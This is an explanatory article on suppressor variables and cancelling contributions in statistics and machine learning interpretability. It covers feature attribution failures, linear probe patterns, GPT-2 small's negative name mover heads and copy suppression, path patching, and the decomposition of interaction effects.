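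Adding a predictor can improve prediction while making a causal estimate worse. Kim points out that if the test score made people better pilots, verbal ability would also correlate with flying, because it raises the score. A correlation of zero suggests that the score has no effect and that score and skill share a cause, such as real mechanical ability. The true effect of the score on flying is then 0, but adding the verbal test moves the score's coefficient further from 0, from 0.5 to 0.67. A classical suppressor has the same causal structure as an instrumental variable, which is related to the outcome only through the treatment. Such a variable can be used to estimate causal effects with a two-stage method, but adding it as an ordinary control amplifies any bias from hidden common causes.

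### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

Later writers extended the idea to variables that do correlate with the outcome. In negative suppression, the second predictor correlates positively with the outcome but gets a negative weight. Statistical Horizons' *when do suppressor effects occur* gives an example in which two predictors correlate 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other. The second predictor's correlation with the first would by itself produce a correlation of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 with the outcome. The actual correlation is only 0.20, so the second predictor's weight is slightly below zero.

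In reciprocal suppression, both predictors correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other. For example, an employer may value both speed and accuracy in typists, but faster typists might make more errors. Each predictor then hides part of the other's value, so both get larger weights when the analyst includes them together than either would get alone. Changing the 0.60 in the previous example to −0.60 shows how strong this effect can be.

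| Type | r₁ | r₂ | r₁₂ | β₁ | β₂ | R², first predictor only | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Negative | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.160 | 0.163 |
| Reciprocal | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

In 1974 the psychologist Anthony Conger defined a suppressor as a variable that increases the size of another predictor's regression weight (or the weights of a set of predictors) when it enters the equation. This definition covers all of these cases, because β₁ is larger than r₁ in each row of the table. It refers only to coefficients, so it also fits the players' reasons in ATLAS.

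Kim shows how little the coefficients reveal about causation, using data on antisocial behavior and two kinds of self-esteem, genuine and narcissistic. Earlier researchers had found in three samples that each kind acted as a suppressor for the other. Kim ran a causal discovery algorithm on the same correlations. In two of the samples, it found no causal link between either kind of self-esteem and antisocial behavior. In the third, the data were compatible with too many causal structures to determine whether there was a link.

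### A classifier that subtracts noise

Machine learning models also learn to use suppressors, and this causes problems for feature attribution methods, which score each input feature's importance. Stefan Haufe and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2014 with a two-input classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) still uses a version of this demonstration as its main example.

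The classifier has to recover a signal z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the signal plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ predicts z no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 is always right.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best weights are in the proportion 1 to −cs₁/s₂. For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, this proportion is 1 to −1.01, so the feature that contains no signal gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude. Accuracy is about 87 percent with the first feature alone and 97 percent with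 both. The ratio also depends on the units, so recording x₂ in units ten times as large makes its weight ten times as large.

Wilming and colleagues derived the attributions that common methods give the noise feature. The table lists the resulting values for the same settings, with the weights scaled to 0.70 and −0.71 so that their squares add up to 1.

| Method | How it scores a feature | Noise feature |
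|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit change in the feature | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values across cases | 0.51 |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output as the feature varies, ignoring its correlation with other features | Slope of −0.71 |
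| SHAP, assuming independent features | Average change in output from learning the feature's value | −0.71 × x₂ |
| LIME | Weight in a simple linear model fitted around one input | Proportional to −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | Sum of gradients along a line from a baseline input | −0.71 × distance from baseline |
| M-plot | Average output among cases that share a value of the feature | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of that average | 0 |
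| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | 0 |

Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, also change the noise feature, x₂. A version of SHAP that allows for correlated features still gives x₂ a nonzero score, which now varies with x₁ as well. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, so the scores depend on what the analyst chooses as the payoff. The noise feature gets a score of exactly zero if the payoff is the variance explained by a single fitted model, but not if the analyst refits the model for each subset of features.

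All the methods that score the noise feature at zero use the correlation between the features. When x₂ is one unit higher, x₁ is on average 1.01 units higher because of the shared noise. That adds 0.71 to the output through x₁, and the weight on x₂ subtracts 0.71. A gradient holds x₁ fixed, so it measures only the subtraction.

The opposing effects here cancel in the model's output and do not involve the target. When a person is weighed in clothes, a two-kilogram coat raises both the scale reading and the correction for clothes by 2 kg, so the estimate stays the same. The coat has no effect on body weight, but it has two opposing effects on the estimate. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar case in which x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target, and the best model adds the two features. Raising x₂ by one unit in the world lowers x₁ by one unit, so the output does not change. In mediation analysis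 terms, x₂ has a direct effect of 1 on the output, an indirect effect of −1 through x₁, and a net effect of 0. A suppressor of the target can therefore be a case of inconsistent mediation when the outcome is the model's output.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal that separated the two classes was in the upper left and lower left corners. A strong noise pattern was in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner contained nothing about the class but could help a classifier cancel the strong noise in the upper left. Weaker noise covered the whole image. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfect at the highest strength.

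Even then, the model weights, permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and several methods designed for neural networks gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the neural network methods, scored it well above the lower left corner, where the signal was undisturbed. The study measured how well each method ranked signal pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while Pattern, FIRM and two neural network versions of Pattern came close to 1. The benchmark used linear classifiers on artificial images, which suits methods built on covariance. It does not measure how often suppressors mislead people in practice.

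### What counts as important

Whether a nonzero score for the noise feature is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Haufe and colleagues hold that an attribution method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for most of what people want from attribution.

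Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good diagnostic model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that the disease depends on age, or may reject a sound model because she knows that it doesn't. In hiring, a nonzero weight on sex could mean that a model favors one sex, or that it is correcting another measurement for a sex difference unrelated to job performance. The weight is the same in both cases, so Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret it without knowing how the data arose.

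The reply is that the model does use the noise feature, so a nonzero score describes the model correctly. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their image benchmark paper that most attribution methods aim to find the features that influence a model's decision, and both features in the two-feature problem do. An engineer who dropped x₂ because Pattern gave it a score of zero would reduce accuracy from 97 to 87 percent. If the sensor for x₂ failed and began to produce unrelated noise of the same size, the model would go on subtracting it, and accuracy would drop to about 81 percent, lower than if the model had never used the feature. An engineer looking for such weak points needs a method that gives x₂ a nonzero score.

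"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced integrated gradients, proposes as an axiom that if two inputs differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Changing only x₂ does change the model's output, so the axiom requires a nonzero score for x₂. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both.

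Experiments that remove features cannot settle the question either. A common way to check an attribution method is to delete the features it ranks highest and see whether the model gets worse. Deleting x₂ does make the model worse, so methods that highlight x₂ pass. Haufe and colleagues object that such checks, like the methods themselves, can credit a feature that carries no information about the target. That objection is fair if the check is supposed to show that a feature carries such information, but the check does show what the model depends on.

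The statistical association property also causes a problem when features matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant independently occurs in half of the population. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it completely. A method with the property would have to give both variants a score of zero, even though Haufe and colleagues list finding interacting genes as one use of attribution. Wilming and colleagues analyze only a linear problem and leave interactions to future work.

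The reply seems stronger for someone studying a model's behavior, provided they draw conclusions only about the model. A nonzero score supports the claim that the output would change if this input changed while the others stayed fixed. It does not support a claim about diseases or job performance, and a negative score does not show that the feature is evidence against the outcome.

### Probe weights and encoding patterns

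The same distinction matters inside a network. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a text is toxic. The probe has one weight for each activation. Some of these weights may improve detection by subtracting noise, so the list of weights is not necessarily the direction in which the network represents the concept.

Suppose one neuron has activation z + η and a second has activation η, where z is the concept and η is unrelated to it. The best probe has weights (1, −1), but the network encodes the concept along (1, 0), because increasing the concept by one unit raises the first neuron's activation by one and leaves the second's unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the weights might wrongly report that the second neuron opposes the concept.

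Haufe's 2014 paper gives a conversion from the weights w to the encoding direction a, which it calls a pattern:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's output, and the denominator, the variance of that output, only sets the scale. If z has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of v, the two entries for the example are:

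First neuron: (1 + v) × 1 + v × (−1) = 1

Second neuron: v × 1 + v × (−1) = 0

The output has a variance of 1, so a = (1, 0), as it should be. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction if all neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but there is little reason to expect this of neurons trained together.

Confusing the probe's direction with the pattern's direction can spoil an experiment. One way to remove a concept from a network is to delete a direction, which means subtracting the activations' component along it. Deleting the probe's direction (1, −1) from the activations (z + η, η) leaves (z/2 + η, z/2 + η). The old probe now always outputs zero, so the deletion appears to have worked, but both neurons still contain the concept at half strength and a new probe could detect it. Deleting the pattern's direction (1, 0) instead removes the concept, leaving (0, η).

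For a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern points in exactly the same direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, so it also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts, such as their length. Both vectors also come from recorded activations. A network can encode a concept that none of its later components use, and only an intervention would reveal this.

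## Attention heads that oppose the right answer in GPT-2 small

Some attention heads lower the score of the right answer. The best-known examples are two heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found them while working out how the model does the name task (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 percent of cases. The model also assigns probability to other words, so the probability of the right name averaged only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study the model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent, presumably because it counts an answer as right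 only if the correct name is ranked above every other token.

### The circuit for the name task

One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
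| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat by using the record from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
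| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little until a researcher disables the name movers |

Despite their name, the S-inhibition heads support the right answer, because they reduce attention to the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from prompts where the two names' roles were swapped, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. Because the circuit relies on repetition, repeating the right name can also cause errors. Adding a sentence that did so, such as "Mary had a good day", cut the difference to 1.23, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 percent of the time.

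The two negative name movers are L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), with layers and heads numbered from zero. Two methods can show that they oppose the right answer.

### Direct logit attribution

To calculate a token's logit, the model rescales the final residual stream and takes its dot product with a fixed vector for that token, the unembedding vector. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit difference splits into one term per component if the rescaling factor s stays at the value it had in that run:

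Contribution of component i = outputᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

Here u_Mary and u_John are the unembedding vectors of the two names. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. It needs only one ordinary run of the model, and the sign of each term shows which name the component favors.

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes straight to the output, so it misses the component's influence on later components. It also gives a component full credit for output that a later component erases. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) cites work by Janiak and colleagues on a four-layer model in which later components removed about 90 percent of what one head had written. The method would credit that head with strong support and the erasing components with strong opposition, although little of either reaches the output.

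### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues instead measured what happened when a head lost its information about the names. They paired each prompt with a version that had three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name is the obvious answer. To measure how much one head, the sender, affects a later part of the model, the receiver, they followed this procedure:

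1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and record the activations from both runs.
2. Start a third run on the original prompt. Freeze every attention head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt.
3. Recompute the MLP blocks and layer normalizations in this run. The change can then reach the receiver through them, but not through another attention head.
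4. Record the value that arrives at the receiver. For a direct effect on the output, the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer.
5. Run the original prompt once more with this value in place of the receiver's own, and compute everything after the receiver as usual. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified run.

The result for each sender is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. "Direct" here means that the effect does not pass through another attention head, though it may pass through MLP blocks. Direct logit attribution also excludes the MLP blocks and does not use an altered prompt, so the two methods can give different numbers for the same head.

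With the output as the receiver, only a few heads had large effects. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit difference, which identified them as name movers, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 sharply increased it. The model favored the right name more strongly without information from L10H7 or L11H10, so they must have been lowering its score.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used the heads' weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a name, then checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. The name was in the top five in more than 95 percent of cases for the name movers and under 20 percent for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the figure was 98 percent for the negative heads and 12 percent for an average head. The negative heads therefore copy names much as the name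 movers do, but with the opposite sign.

The researchers then worked backwards. They used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver (a query determines which earlier tokens a head attends to) and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then used the S-inhibition heads as the receiver and found heads that detect repetition. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, path patching differs from other kinds of patching in its ability to measure how components affect each other.

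### What a search for supporting heads would miss

To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average and measured the remaining logit difference. The 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit, with no negative or backup heads and fewer of the heads that detect repetition, came within 0.1 of the full model. A researcher who kept only positive contributors and stopped when the total matched could easily settle on the smaller circuit and consider it better. This is a real example of the problem Heimersheim and Nanda describe, where leaving out opposing heads and some supporting ones makes an explanation look complete.

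Including the opposing and backup heads improved the explanation but did not complete it. The researchers tested both circuits by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. When they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, the 26-head circuit continued to resemble the model, while the smaller one fell well below the model. Both circuits failed when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations of heads, which produced gaps of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the model.

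A circuit that leaves out the negative heads also can't be used to predict what happens when something weakens them. Wang and colleagues found that disabling both heads raised the 26-head circuit's logit difference to 4.07, higher than the full model's.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what L10H7 does on ordinary text. They found that it mainly counteracts the model's tendency to repeat words from the context, in three steps:

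1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, including "war", more likely.

In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" in the prompt and lowers its logit. The only difference is that the repeated word is the right answer. The head does not lower the logit enough to change the model's top choice.

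The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" directly and lower it indirectly through the negative heads, a pattern called inconsistent mediation. L10H7 acts as a counterweight, meaning that its contribution grows with the signal it opposes. When researchers disable the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, which is part of the reason the model recovers.

The weights of L10H7 support the second and third steps. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, that token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They also calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream predicted a single token. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the head attended most to an earlier copy of the predicted token.

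McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains by building a stripped-down version of the head. At each position, this version takes information only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and keeps only the part of the output that lowers those tokens' logits. Average values replace the rest. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the intact model, and did the same after replacing the head's entire direct output with its average. The divergence was 76.9 percent smaller with the stripped-down head than with the averaged output, so by this measure copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

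The 76.9 percent figure depends on the measure. The model's loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The stripped-down version recovered 82 percent of the head's effect on average loss, but only 45 percent when the researchers averaged the size of each change regardless of direction. The same kind of simplification also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so 76.9 percent is less distinctive than it may seem. A stricter test, which recalculated the head's attention using only the directions of the predicted tokens, recovered 25 percent, or 61 percent after adjustments for related words and for differences between tokens. The evidence that L10H7 suppresses copying is strong, but the account of when and how strongly it does so is incomplete.

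### A head that is useful on average

Removing L10H7 raises the model's average loss on ordinary text, so the head is useful overall. However, McDougall and colleagues found that it worsened almost as many next-token predictions as it improved. Its average benefit comes partly from large improvements in a few cases. The 5 percent of predictions it affected most accounted for half of its loss reduction, and 80 percent of a sample from that group met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

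Other heads also have mixed effects. Most heads in the last three layers did direct harm on more than a quarter of predictions, and two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, did harm on more than half but helped on average. A test on a single task can therefore easily make a useful head look harmful. The name task is a particularly unfavorable test of L10H7 because the right answer is always a word from the prompt.

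McDougall and colleagues also examined calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right. They removed each head's direct contribution in turn and measured the change. Most heads made the model more overconfident, but L10H7 made it less overconfident and spread probability more evenly over the possible next tokens.

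McDougall and colleagues write in their appendix that the model goes from overconfident to underconfident when L10H7 is missing. This conflicts with their result that the head reduces overconfidence, because removing such a head should have the opposite effect. The sentence in the appendix probably has the direction reversed, since their plot and the rest of their discussion support the result. They do not conclude that the head developed to reduce overconfidence. It may have developed to correct crude copying by earlier heads, with better calibration as a side effect.

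Heads like L10H7 also appear in other models. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the same weight test picked out two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the right answer in the name task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, a separate family.

### Opposing contributions in eighteen models

Oskin looked for opposition among much smaller components, each either one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head's output. GPT-2 small has 46,080 of these components, including 64 channels in each head. The study covers 18 models, 12 of which were released by other developers and range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

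Oskin applied direct logit attribution to each model's most likely next token and added up the positive and negative contributions separately. Across the 18 models, the negative total was a median of seven times the net. In the study's main model, which Oskin trained from scratch using GPT-2 small's architecture, it was 20 times the net.

Oskin's abstract puts this as seven times the mass "carrying" the predicted token, which is easy to misread as seven times the supporting total. But if opposition exceeded support, the net would be negative. Write N for the net. If the opposing total is 7N, the supporting total must be 8N, so opposition is seven-eighths of support, and the degree of suppression is:

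1 − N / (8N + 7N) = 1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.93

For the main model, the totals are 21N and 20N, and the degree of suppression is about 0.98.

Cancellation on this scale affects any count of the components behind a prediction. Oskin ranked the main model's components from most positive to most negative and added up their contributions until the sum reached 90 percent of the net, which took a median of 53 components. Reaching 90 percent of all the positive contributions took 11,974 components, and 90 percent of the total absolute size took 23,971. For the released GPT-2 small, 81 components reached 90 percent of the net and 21,390 reached 90 percent of the absolute total.

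The highest-ranked components clearly matter, since removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing small random sets changed 5 percent at most. But the count of 53 is small partly because counting stops once the components' sum reaches 0.9N. The remaining supporting components add another 20.1N, and the opposing ones subtract 20N. A small count therefore shows that the other components' contributions nearly cancel, not that those components are irrelevant.

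Oskin regards most of this cancelling activity as a by-product of moving information between layers rather than suppression of particular words. To test this, Oskin found pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In GPT-2 small, opposition to the losing token was not unusually strong. Its opposing total was 0.86 times its supporting total, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token and 1.01 for a random token.

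This result is compatible with copy suppression. A single head's contribution could easily go unnoticed in a total over 46,080 components, and Oskin did not choose passages in which the losing token was a copied word. But the result does mean that a large opposing total is not, on its own, evidence of components like L10H7.

### When removal costs less than attribution predicts

If contributions added up, removing a set of components would lower the predicted token's logit by the sum of their contributions. In Oskin's main model, removing the top 4, 16 and 64 components typically lowered it by only 42, 50 and 47 percent of that sum, respectively. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components change their outputs after the removal.

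These percentages come from one model and may not hold for others. They may also partly reflect layer normalization. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. In the released GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted damage was negative when Oskin calculated it from raw logits. Oskin considers that value meaningless and prefers to measure damage by the margin between the predicted token and its closest rival.

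Opposing contributions also affect the reverse experiment, in which a researcher keeps a small set of components and replaces all the others. Oskin kept only the components that made up 90 percent of the net. The main model still produced the same token in 33 percent of cases when the other components were replaced with zero, 5 percent with average values, and 3 percent with values from other inputs. Replacing them with zero also removes the opposing contributions, so the predicted token can have a higher logit than in the intact model.

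### How the choice of units changes the result

The ratio of seven depends on how the analyst divides the whole into components, as does the degree of suppression in a mediation analysis. Splitting a component can increase the total absolute size or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it, because |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y| for any two contributions x and y. Oskin's counts also change with the unit. Treating each attention head as one component reduced the median number of components needed for 90 percent of the net from 53 to 24.

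Attention channels are a particularly arbitrary unit. A channel's contribution is its activation times its effect on the logit per unit of activation. Suppose two channels each have an activation of 1, with effects of 1 and −0.8. They contribute 1 and −0.8, for a net of 0.2 and an absolute total of 1.8. In a standard attention head, a researcher can rotate the channels by adjusting the weights on both sides of them, without changing the head's output for any input. After a 45-degree rotation, one channel has an activation of about 1.41 and an effect of about 0.14, so it contributes 0.2. The other has an activation of 0 and contributes nothing, so the opposition disappears. MLP neurons can't be rotated freely, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input.

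Centring the logits also matters because the softmax ignores any amount added equally to all of them. A component that raised every logit by 5 would not change the probabilities, but raw attribution would still credit it with +5 for the predicted token. Raw logits are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Oskin's data for the released GPT-2, the typical logit of a confidently predicted token was −77.8.

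Oskin deals with this by subtracting the average effect over the vocabulary from each component's effect on the predicted token. This removes shifts shared by all tokens, but it doesn't give the same results as the logit difference. Suppose a component raises "Mary" by 2 and "John" by 3 and leaves the other roughly 50,000 tokens alone. It supports "Mary" by almost 2 relative to the vocabulary average but opposes "Mary" by 1 relative to "John". Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that a component opposes an answer should state what that answer is being compared with.

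Part of each contribution may also be constant. In Oskin's main model, components' average outputs, which do not depend on the position in the text, made up about three quarters of the total absolute size. Removing this constant part changed the comparison of losing and bystander tokens very little. However, in an otherwise similar model that Oskin trained, four attention channels with large constant outputs distorted the net, making it negative in 39 percent of test cases. Without the constants, this fell to 3 percent.

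None of this undermines the finding about the two negative name movers, because Wang and colleagues used whole heads, compared two specific names and tested the effect by intervention. The ratio of seven applies much less well outside its original setting, and comparing it with a figure based on heads or on learned features would be misleading.

### The limits of path patching

Path patching avoids some of these problems because it measures the result of a specific change, but there are too many paths to test one at a time. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or bypass them, then go through the MLP block or bypass it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through the 12 layers. This count ignores the different text positions a head can read from and the difference between its queries, keys and values.

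Wang and colleagues kept the search manageable by starting at the output and pursuing only the heads with large effects. The drawback is that a head may escape notice if it acts through many weak routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test any set of paths at once. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and bypasses around both, this gives:

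Output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each of the four copies of x corresponds to one of the four paths. The copies are normally identical, but a researcher can replace one, such as x₃, with another input and leave the others unchanged. The result is a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

The formula also shows why path effects may not add up to the net effect. The paths from x₂ and x₃ meet inside f₁, so if f₁ is nonlinear, the effect of changing one can depend on the other. Suppose f₁ outputs 1 when its input is 2 and 0 when its input is 1 or less, and each path currently adds 1 to the input. Cutting either path alone lowers the output by 1, and so does cutting both. The separate effects add up to −2, but the joint effect is −1.

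Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. They studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, and tested whether a few simple paths were enough to supply each head's queries, keys and values. On a scale where 100 percent means no change in loss, limiting the values to these paths gave 64.1 percent, limiting the queries 48.7 percent and limiting the keys 53.3 percent. Limiting all three gave 28.2 percent. The three separate drops add up to about 134 percentage points, while the joint drop was about 72. Some of this gap could come from the measure, which uses the absolute change in loss on each token and so doesn't show when increases and decreases cancel. The researchers warn that comparing average losses instead can make a poor explanation look good, because improvements on some inputs cancel damage on others.

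In one set of tests by Wang and colleagues, disabling both negative name movers raised the logit difference by more than the sum of their separate effects. The 26-head circuit had a logit difference of 2.62. Disabling L10H7 raised it to 3.27, a gain of 0.65, and disabling L11H10 raised it to 3.13, a gain of 0.51. Those gains add up to 1.16, but disabling both heads raised the difference to 4.07, a gain of 1.45. (The shortfall of 0.46 reported elsewhere in their paper implies a starting value of 3.10, which would make the mismatch larger.) Copy suppression may explain this. When one negative head is missing, the prediction of "Mary" stays stronger, and the other head can respond by suppressing it more. The effect of disabling either head therefore depends on whether the other is still working.

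## Interaction effects in the same GPT-2 circuit

The circuit for the name task has heads besides the two negative name movers whose effects depend on other heads. For some heads, this dependence is larger than the effect measured by noising the head, so noising and denoising give very different figures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived the exact difference between the two figures and measured it for every head in the circuit.

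### Four runs of the model

They used 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each clean prompt x, such as the one about Mary and John at the store, has a corrupted version x* with three unrelated names. For any head M, a researcher can combine the two prompts with the head's two outputs in four ways:

| | Head's corrupted output | Head's clean output |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | Y(x*, M(x*)), the corrupted run | Y(x*, M(x)), denoising |
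| Clean prompt | Y(x, M(x*)), noising | Y(x, M(x)), the clean run |

Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in each run. Three quantities follow:

Pure indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Pure direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Interaction = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*, M(x*))

The pure indirect effect is what the head's clean output achieves when everything else is corrupted. The pure direct effect is what everything else achieves when the head is corrupted. Adding all three quantities leaves the clean run minus the corrupted run, which is the net effect. Adding only the pure indirect effect and the interaction leaves the clean run minus the noising run:

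Net effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

Noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

In the variant of the two-path example where the refusal component depends on the direct signal, the score is 0 in the corrupted run, 0 after denoising, 0.8 after noising and 0.1 in the clean run. The pure indirect effect is therefore 0, the pure direct effect is 0.8, and the interaction is 0.1 − 0 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.7.

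Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the denoising result, while the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the noising result, so it is simplest to drop "natural" and call the two the pure indirect effect and the noising effect. Robins and Greenland introduced the older term, "pure", in 1992, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl kept their definition of the pure direct effect but renamed it. As a compromise, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects.

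Epidemiologists call the third quantity mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four terms. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) give medical examples in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. Radiation that permanently damages the gonads causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so that effect is pure.

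### Why the interaction arises

An interaction requires a route around the component and later computation that does more than add its inputs. A transformer always has such a route, because the residual stream that a head reads from also feeds the other heads in the same layer and continues to the next layer. Noising a head changes what that head writes, but these other routes still carry clean information.

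Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) analyzed this structure in general in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. One of their examples is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. Isolating the effect of AZT along every path except the one through antibiotics would require using the value pneumonia takes with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value it takes without AZT for its effect on treatment. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it "changes its story" from one path to the other. They proved that when there is a recanting witness, experiments cannot determine the effect without further assumptions, though linear models are an exception.

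The residual stream entering a layer is a recanting witness for every head in that layer, because isolating one head requires the stream to have its clean value on the path into the head and its corrupted value on the path around it. Denoising sets both values this way, so researchers can measure the pure indirect effect precisely. However, the head may have a different effect when the path around it carries clean information.

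How much the effect changes depends on three things: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later computation curves. Suppose the later computation squares its input, the clean prompt adds 1 through the head and 2 through the bypass, and the corrupted prompt adds nothing. The four runs give 9, 1, 4 and 0, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. This equals 1 × 2 × 2, the two changes multiplied by the second derivative of the square. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved the general version:

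Interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the head's output and in the bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either the head's output or the bypass is the same for both prompts, or if the later computation simply adds the effects of the head's output and the bypass.

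That last condition often holds in artificial test models. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to check patching methods against a known answer. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on larger interactions.

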